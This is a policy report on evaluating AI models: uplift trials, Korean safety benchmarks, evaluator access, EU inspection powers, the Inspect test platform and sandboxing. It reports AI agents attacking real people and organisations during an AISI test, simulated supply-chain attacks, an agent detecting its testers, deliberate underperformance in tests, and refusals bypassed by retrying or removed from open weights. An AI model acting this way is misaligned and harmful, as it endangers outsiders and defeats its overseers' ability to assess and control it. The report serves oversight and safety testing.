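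Evaluators test agents for more serious misbehaviour. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. AISI also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations, so the problem extends beyond simulations.

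A bad result in a propensity test is good evidence that the behaviour can happen, but does not show how often it would happen in normal use. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the behaviour won't happen, because the scenarios cover only a few of the situations an agent will meet and some models can detect when they are being tested.

### How much a model helps people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had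 their safety filters off, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in the task of growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have slightly hindered people or substantially helped them.

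This was a pass, but not a strong one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still makes a very large gain unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many participants didn't make full use of the ones they had. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

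The trial also gives a reason not to rely on written biology tests. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, even though the researchers had chosen models that did well on those tests.

Anyone planning an uplift study has to decide in advance whose performance matters and how much improvement would be alarming. Developers have not agreed on this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares their published policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Amazon's and OpenAI's both refer to people without expertise, but only Amazon's explicitly addresses whether such a person could succeed reliably. The same trial could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

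### Why one kind of test is not enough

A weak model can pass most safety tests because it isn't good at much. A model that cannot write working attack code will pass a dangerous-capability test even if it has no safeguards. It may also do well on a harmful-output benchmark if judges mark its muddled answers as harmless. These results no longer apply once the developer releases a more capable model.

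That can happen quickly. LG AI Research, the Korean LG group's AI laboratory, published K-EXAONE in January 2026 and a successor more than three times its size in July. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 49.4 to 68.2, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. This benchmark does not measure hacking, but an evaluator who had judged the first model safe because it lacked coding skill would have had to test the second from scratch. Testing the safeguards as well would at least show whether the developer had any in place before the model became more skilled.

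Safeguards are the weak point of open-weight models. A developer can monitor users, filter answers and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model. Trained refusals remain after release, but AISI notes that people who have the model's parameters can often remove them easily. Sometimes people can get past refusals just by trying again, as AISI's evaluators did when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of their hacking tasks.

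Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). For an open-weight model with a dangerous skill, safeguards that test well therefore offer little protection against a capable attacker. Evaluators should measure what the model can do with its refusals removed, and do it before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters after the joint assessment.

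Users may also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) measured unsafe answers to 200 risky prompts before and after harmless fine-tuning. The rate rose by 10.5 percentage points in Korean, from a base of 6 per cent, but by 1.8 points in English. A model judged the answers, and it may be unreliable in Korean. In a related check, it flagged many more Korean answers to harmless prompts after the fine-tuning, and four human readers split evenly on whether unsafe answers had increased. The finding is uncertain, but it is a good reason to repeat the safety tests in Korean after any fine-tuning.

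### Safety in a national language and under national law

Translated safety tests have the same weakness as translated capability benchmarks, so they miss dangers rooted in local culture and law. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the structure of a proven test prompt but replaces its content with local material, and uses this method to build KoRSET, a Korean benchmark.

*ROK-FORTRESS*, from the American data company Scale AI, shows how translation can also distort results. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, and found that the models gave less harmful help in Korean. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. Some of the apparent safety in Korean had come from jailbreaks working less well in that language.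 Governments have also run joint multilingual tests, but these cannot replace a test that covers a country's own laws and disputes.

The most prominent Korean safety score is the 97.83 that LG announced for K-EXAONE on KGC-SAFETY, a test LG built itself. LG compared it with 92.48 for an OpenAI model and 66.15 for an Alibaba model, Digital Today reported. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same scores for the two foreign models, after rounding, but 96.1 for K-EXAONE. The most likely explanation is that LG tested a different version of its model or ran the test again.

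KGC-SAFETY has 2,260 items, ten for each of 226 risk areas that LG defined. Sixty of these areas cover topics that are particularly sensitive in Korea, and their criteria are based on the constitution, statutes such as the National Security Act, and settled historical fact. For example, one question is worded to get the model to agree that people who fled North Korea are not really citizens, and an answer that denies their legal status counts as unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, marks each answer as safe or unsafe.

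This is a serious attempt to fill a gap, and the items on Korean law cover topics that foreign tests mostly ignore. But LG chose the risks, wrote the criteria and questions, ran the test and announced the result. LG's previous model had scored only 58.0, so the company probably trained K-EXAONE towards the behaviour that its criteria describe. Developers should train their models to be safe, but a high score after such training shows mainly that the model follows LG's idea of safety, which a court, a ministry or the public might not share.

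LG's own figures from July 2026 make it possible to compare its test with the one from Scale AI.

| Model | KGC-SAFETY (built by LG) | ROK-FORTRESS (built by Scale AI) |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |

K-EXAONE beat all three foreign models on LG's test but only one of them on Scale AI's. The two tests cover different dangers, so this does not prove that LG's is biased. K-EXAONE 2.0 came first on both, which is better evidence of safety than either score alone, although LG ran both tests and Scale AI's had been public for more than two months. LG AI Research gave only the average of the two scores, 94.6, when it announced the new model, so readers could not tell that it had scored ten points lower on Scale AI's test.

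Other Korean developers also write safety tests. Edaily reports that the telecommunications company KT and Korea University built one with 14,135 items, on subjects that include lease fraud and the territorial dispute over Dokdo. If each developer reports results on its own test, a funder cannot compare the results. The government would do better to set the legal criteria itself, have Korean lawyers check a sample of the judge's marks, and keep the final questions hidden from every competitor.

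### Whether a test can show that a danger is absent

A model that completes a simulated attack clearly has the skill, but if it fails, it may lack the skill or the evaluators may not have elicited it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

In an early benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, without retraining it, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. An official who had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

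A test can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, all ten attempts will fail about 35 per cent of the time, so AISI and CAISI could easily have reported that the model never completed the attack.

Barnett and Thiergart also object that a model might deliberately do badly in a test, and that evaluators cannot test for dangers they have not thought of. They argue that propensity tests can reveal bad intentions but cannot give robust evidence of good ones.

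The usual reply is that officials need enough evidence to choose between releasing a model, restricting it and testing it further, and rarely need proof that a danger is absent. Repeated tests with better tools make a missed skill less likely, and a safety margin allows for some of what the tests still miss. A funder could, for instance, restrict a model once it averages 15 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, rather than waiting until it completes them all. Evidence about safeguards can also support the release of a model that does have a dangerous skill. A developer can put all this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous skill, as well as an example of a safety case that relies on safeguards.

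Safety margins depend on easier skills appearing well before dangerous ones, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they always will. Kimi K3's results partly support this doubt, because the model had already completed a full attack even though its average of 17 steps seemed comfortably short of one.

They do accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting results from it. This is plausible when the attackers are amateurs and the model is closed. It is much less plausible once the parameters are public, because attackers can then work on the model for years with tools that did not exist when the evaluators tested it. Tests are least able to rule out misbehaviour by the model itself. A clean result can therefore support a decision only about a specific version of the model, a specific group of attackers and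 a limited period.

### Safety tests for the ministry

The ministry does not need to run its own tests of hacking or biological skills. The model it is considering is already public, so using it for grant work gives attackers nothing new. But the agency that funded the model should pay for dangerous-capability tests before each release, because its decisions could affect whether the developer releases the parameters.

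The ministry should concentrate on its own users and documents. It could start with a few hundred risky requests in Korean, each paired with a harmless one from real grant work, and have officers check a sample of the model judge's marks. It should then hide hostile instructions in test proposals and count how often the model follows them. It should run both tests on the compressed copy and in the mode it plans to use. K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on LG's test when it reasoned before answering and 88.4 when it did not, according to LG AI Research. If the ministry later fine-tunes the model on past summaries, it should rerun both tests.

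## Getting access to models and appointing independent evaluators

Only a model's developer can give an evaluator access to it before release, with its refusals and filters switched off. Even an open-weight model is unavailable to outsiders until its developer publishes the parameters, so a funder or regulator that wants early results must get access by agreement, contract or law.

### What each level of access makes possible

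In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compare what evaluators can learn at different depths of access. They worry most about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. Poor access can also cause false positives, where evaluators overestimate an ability because they lack context or time to rerun a test.

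The shallowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. Evaluators can run benchmarks on it and attack the safeguards as an outsider would. But the model may refuse tasks it is able to do, so tests can miss some of its capabilities, and the developer's request limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. The model is also already on the market, so customers may already be exposed to any danger the evaluators find.

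At the next level of access, the developer gives evaluators a pre-release version of the model without trained refusals and switches off the filters. They can then measure the model's capabilities and compare this version with the protected one to see how much difference the safeguards make. Evaluators can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so when the model fails a task, the cause may be a poor prompt rather than a lack of capability.

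Access to the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, helps evaluators explain such failures. Suppose a model scores zero on a hacking task, but its reasoning correctly identifies the flaw and ends with a decision not to exploit it. The score is then a poor measure of the model's skill. However, the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Charnock and colleagues also note that tests based only on inputs and outputs have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

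Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, as an attacker might. This helps them better estimate the limits of the model's capabilities, and it matters most for models that users will be able to modify. The tests can still miss a skill that different training data would have brought out.

Charnock and colleagues put log-probabilities at the same level. These show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2 per cent of the time, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 13 per cent chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2 per cent probability directly.

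Full access to the weights allows evaluators to inspect and change a model's internal activity while it runs. On open models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed, and they may help detect deliberate underperformance. The developer can offer these operations through a controlled interface on its own servers, so the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried this on a closed model by January 2026, so its value there is plausible but unconfirmed. Evaluators can misread internal activity, and the weights alone don't show which tools and filters the finished product will have.

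Evaluators can fill that last gap by reading internal documents and talking to staff. They can also learn what the developer removed from the training data and whether its own tests gave conflicting results. The most limited form of this access is an assurance without supporting records, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full reports and transcripts let an evaluator check such a statement, although a company can still choose which records to show.

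Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is rarely enough time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. The developer may change the model during a long test period, so evaluators should repeat a few tests on the final version.

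Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Versions without refusals or filters, with visible reasoning | Training topics, system instructions, a summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
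| 2 | Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
| 3 | Internal activity and full access to filters | Full internal reports, transcripts and details of training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

They think leading developers could reach level 2 now. They worked from public information, so some companies may already give more access in private.

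### Voluntary agreements

The American testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Voluntary agreements can give evaluators substantial access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

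Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI at the same time. According to *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft will develop test methods, datasets and workflows with the American centre and study high-risk capabilities and safeguards with the British AISI. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, so this cooperation should improve the tests. But evaluators should not use a jointly built dataset to compare Microsoft with its rivals, because Microsoft will have seen the questions.

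Voluntary access can also stop at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A model can launch during even a short interruption like this one.

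An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The evidence on whether this softens findings is mixed. In September 2026 AISI published unflattering results about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra despite relying on the company's cooperation. The American centre no longer publishes its reports. ABC News reported that critics fear its findings may be altered or muted in deference to the industry, but nobody has shown that this has happened. The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, probably makes it more dependent on the companies' help.

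Outsiders cannot easily check the terms of access. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A public evaluator can protect itself by settling publication rights before testing starts. The developer could correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker, but should not be able to veto the conclusions. The evaluator should also be free to report what access the developer refused.

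### Access as a condition of public money

A research funder can ask for access to a model before it pays. Suppose a Korean agency offers a developer a grant in four instalments. The contract could require the developer to provide a version of the model that does not refuse requests, fine-tuning access, log-probabilities, an outline of the training data and a named engineer to answer questions, all at least 20 business days before it releases the parameters. The agency would pay the last instalment only after the evaluators confirmed receiving all of this.

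Computing time gives the funder similar leverage. If the developer trains its model on a public supercomputer, the contract could let evaluators test copies there at agreed points during training. The weights would stay on the machine, which would remove one of the developer's main security concerns, and the agency would learn about a dangerous skill months before release.

The terms of access should be the same for every competitor. If one developer gives evaluators four weeks and another gives them four days, some of the difference between their results will come from the difference in time. Everyone should also know the terms before applying, because a small company may need to budget for staff to support the tests.

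This approach works only with developers that want the money. A Korean grant gives the agency no leverage over OpenAI, and its leverage over a domestic company weakens after the final payment. The contract should therefore cover later versions of the model for a fixed period, perhaps two years. The agency also has a conflict of interest, since a bad result could make its choice of developer look poor. An outside organisation should run the safety tests and be free to publish the results.

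### Legal power in the European Union

The EU can demand access to a model even if the developer wants nothing from the EU. *Article 92* of the AI Act, reproduced by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the law, if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

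The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. It starts with a formal decision, in which the Commission must specify the technical means, tools and components it wants, the conditions of access and the deadline. Article 92 also requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, and the fines for refusing. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, which matter because 50,000 test runs at 100 an hour would take three weeks.

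Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission may ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. This access may match what the provider gives its own employees, and the provider must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. As written, this goes beyond the third level in the table, though the regulation does not mention interviews with staff.

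The Commission may then require the provider to turn off any logging that could record its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the provider could train the model on the test questions or work out which risk the Commission is investigating. But logs are a standard defence against theft, and Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails for this reason. A sensible compromise would be to record when evaluators connect and how much data leaves the system, but not their prompts or the model's answers.

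A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds initial evidence of an infringement.

### Choosing independent evaluators

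The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. To find experts, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria. It may use the replies to build a standing list and later appoint people from it without a new call, which should save time when a new model raises an urgent concern. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules.

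Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests, protect confidential information and remain independent throughout the appointment.

A tie found in the 12-month check does not automatically disqualify an expert. An expert who did paid work for Google eight months ago could still evaluate an OpenAI model if the Commission judged the tie unimportant. A strict ban would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to test leading models, since developers are among the main buyers of such tests. The regulation says "at least" 12 months, so the Commission can also look further back. The provider may object to an expert,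 but an objection can end the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria.

Evaluators whom developers hire need separate rules. The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring them on qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. Under the proposal, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Such independence is hard to achieve when the provider pays the evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had stated in June that the workshop would not cover experts whom the Commission itself appoints.

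The same conflict of interest is about to arise in the United States. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. A public body could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the company.

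Closer contact creates further risks to independence. In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal models, systems, documents and staff over a long period, much as employees do. The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November, asks who should settle disputes about scope, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods. Rotation would help keep evaluators from becoming too friendly with their hosts, though each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

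### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No decision demanding access to a model under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December.

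The office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. It had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so a demand for access might be challenged in court. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had already warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

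Compulsion is therefore likely to be slow the first time. It may also make the developer's staff less helpful, and evaluators often need their advice to get the best performance from a model. For example, a company can meet every technical demand in a decision without telling evaluators that a different setting would double the model's score.

Negotiation can also be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for it. The Commission's new powers took effect about five weeks before the news of ENISA's access and may have strengthened its position, in which case the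 threat of a formal decision could prove more useful than issuing one.

### Developers' objections to deeper access

Developers' most serious objection concerns security. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with access to the model's internal activity might be able to reconstruct some of its parameters. Notes from a safeguard test would be valuable to criminals, and a malicious evaluator could use a model that does not refuse requests to plan an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass trade secrets between them.

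Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks when they admit inspectors. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, issue accounts that expire, limit each evaluator to the information the task requires, and show the most sensitive documents only on its premises. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks, but they should not stop evaluators from reporting a danger.

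This reply is convincing for fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which some developers have already offered through an interface. It is weaker for full access to the weights, because software that would let outsiders examine a model without seeing its secrets is still inefficient for very large computations. Evaluators who want a copy of the weights should therefore have to explain which test they cannot run on the developer's servers and show that they can store the copy securely.

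Developers also object that evaluations take staff time and delay releases. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the work. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test period, since evaluators who can see log-probabilities need fewer repeated answers to reach the same precision. But designing a new test still takes time, so a developer planning a large jump in capability should include the 20 business days in its release schedule from the start.

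## Building a test platform and containing the models tested on it

Evaluators need software that sends test items to the model and, if the test involves tools, a safe environment for the model to work in. According to AISI, most teams build these from scratch because few organisations document theirs. AISI has published much of its platform and an account of how its containment failed in July 2026.

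### One test item's path through the software

An evaluation framework is software that sends test items to models, scores the answers and keeps the logs. AISI released its free framework, Inspect, in May 2024. According to AISI's documentation, an Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of items, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks the answer.

Suppose the Korean ministry wants to know whether a model can check grant budgets. One item in its dataset consists of a spreadsheet, a question about how much project 17 spent on equipment over three years, and the correct answer, 48,200,000 won. Inspect copies the spreadsheet into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can use tools without affecting other systems. The solver puts the question and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model.

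The model cannot open the spreadsheet directly, so it replies with a request to run a short program that adds up the equipment costs. Inspect runs the program in the sandbox, but the program crashes because some cells contain commas. Inspect returns the output to the model in a second call. The model corrects the program, gets a total on the next attempt and answers "48.2 million won".

An exact-match scorer gives this answer zero because its formatting differs from the answer key. The log contains every prompt, tool call, output and score, so an evaluator who reads it can see that the answer was correct. The team can then write a scorer that converts amounts to plain numbers and apply it to the saved answer without paying for another run. If nobody read the log, the ministry would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't read a budget.

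Simple tests in Inspect need very little code. An example from SambaNova, a company that hosts models, has a solver that calls the model once, an exact-match scorer and a single command to run the test. Evaluators can repeat the test on another model by changing the model's name in the command. *Construct Evaluations Using Modular Tasks* describes solvers that do more, such as asking the model to reason step by step and then criticise its own answer. Each extra step can change the score, so two teams that both used Inspect may have run quite different tests, and they should publish their solvers along with their results.

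A companion collection, Inspect Evals, adds more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and work as an agent. AISI's catalogue lists the number of items in each test and whether it needs a sandbox. ClassEval, for example, has 100 coding items and needs a sandbox. With the collection, a team doesn't have to rewrite other people's prompts and scorers, a frequent source of small differences between published scores. The ministry's 100 private questions aren't in the collection, but Inspect can read them from an ordinary spreadsheet file. Singapore's Moonshot focuses more on finished applications.

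### The five layers of AISI's platform

A framework is only part of a platform. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, divides the whole platform into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

AISI's evaluation framework is Inspect. Without a common framework, each researcher writes separate scripts, and one model may score higher than another only because its script allowed longer answers.

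Isolate consists of the sandboxes, which provide stronger containment for riskier work. If an agent runs its commands on an ordinary office computer, a simple mistake could delete the evaluators' files.

Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, recording the calls and controlling spending. Without it, researchers tend to hold their own account keys, and nobody can easily find out who sent a secret test question to which company. Mistakes can also be expensive. One run on AISI's simulated network cost $85 with a closed model, so at that price a researcher who typed 1,000 runs instead of 10 would spend $85,000 instead of $850.

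Run is the layer where researchers work. It gives them a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn a finished tool into something colleagues can use. Without it, a programme's test data ends up on personal laptops, and a test may become impossible to repeat when its author leaves.

A large test platform has enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, takes up about 750 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte, so it needs at least ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text it is processing. A programme without such machines has to rent the model from a hosting company, which will see the test questions and may run a compressed version of the model.

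AISI has released the code for Inspect, Inspect Evals and its main sandboxing tools. The Playbook explains AISI's methods for the other layers and links to code where it exists, so a new programme should expect to build some parts itself. The programme can add the layers gradually. The ministry could run its three public benchmarks with Inspect and a spending limit, while a funder that tests models' hacking skills before release needs all five layers.

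### What a sandbox restricts

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping into the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach, including the internet. A sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The budget test needs only one programming tool, moderate host isolation and no network access.

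Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request. This keeps the scorer, the answer key and the account keys out of reach of the agent's commands. An agent might still attack Inspect through the output its commands return, and AISI was considering defences against this in 2025.

The toolkit offers three ways to build a sandbox. Docker Compose runs containers, which start quickly but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so an agent must get through another barrier to reach the host. AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk tests.

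Sandboxes can also leak information. In an experiment the AI Security Institute reported in April 2026, a sandboxed agent worked out who was testing it, and repeated attempts to harden the sandbox did not stop it.

### Building, adopting or renting

AISI spent two years building its platform. Apollo Research had also built its own framework but replaced it with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that Apollo said would have taken it months to build, notably secure sandboxes for agents. METR built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. These cases come from AISI's announcement of the Playbook, and AISI had no reason to include teams that tried Inspect and gave up. Still, a new programme would have more to gain from adopting Inspect than Apollo did, since Apollo already had a working framework.

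Inspect is free, but a programme that adopts it has to manage frequent updates. According to AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the package was still in beta in May 2026, and AISI had issued 66 versions in the first 20 weeks of the year, about one every two days. A team that updated halfway through a competition might score the first and last models with slightly different software, so it should choose one version, record the version number and keep that version until the competition ends. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and its licence lets anyone copy and modify it, so a programme could continue to use Inspect even if AISI stopped supporting it.

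Public budgets give only a rough idea of what a platform costs. The British government has put £360 million into AISI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but the money also pays for research and for staff who do much more than maintain software.

If an engineer costs a small programme £90,000 a year, including overheads, four engineers who spend two years building a platform cost £720,000 before anyone tests a model. One engineer who adapts Inspect over three months, the length of Apollo's trial, costs £22,500, or £90,000 if kept on for the full year. Ten runs on the simulated network for each of five closed models would add $4,250 in fees. Staff is by far the largest cost for a programme of this size, so adopting an existing platform makes more sense than building one. Fees matter more when evaluators run thousands of long agent tests.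 AISI has released a tool called optstop that it says reduces fees by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Renting means paying a contractor to run tests on the contractor's platform. This suits a body that needs one difficult evaluation and has no engineers, and several small bodies could share the cost. But the client depends on containment it did not design. The testing company Irregular admitted in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally left internet access open in some tests and that some models had then taken offensive action in the real world. Sibenco reports that incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all arose in Irregular's environment, and concludes that clients remain responsible for work they outsource. OpenAI has since said it will review how outside firms test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for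 stopping a test, CyberScoop reported.

A public client should put the same points in its contract. The contract should give it the right to inspect the network settings before the first run, receive the complete logs and order an immediate stop. If nobody on its staff can understand the settings, it should hire an independent engineer for a few days to check them.

### The incident of July 2026

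On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, and nobody had noticed for up to three days.

The evaluation compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

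| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

This behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 runs (21 per cent), but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent.

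AISI found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. It gave much of the credit to suspicious and careful members of the public, and said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which means they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone either.

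In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. This may have encouraged agents to do so, but they also went beyond it in runs with correct instructions. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because AISI had not built real-time monitoring for this evaluation.

Open internet access was the decisive weakness. On a closed network, a bad prompt or a badly behaved model would have spoiled some runs without affecting anyone outside it.

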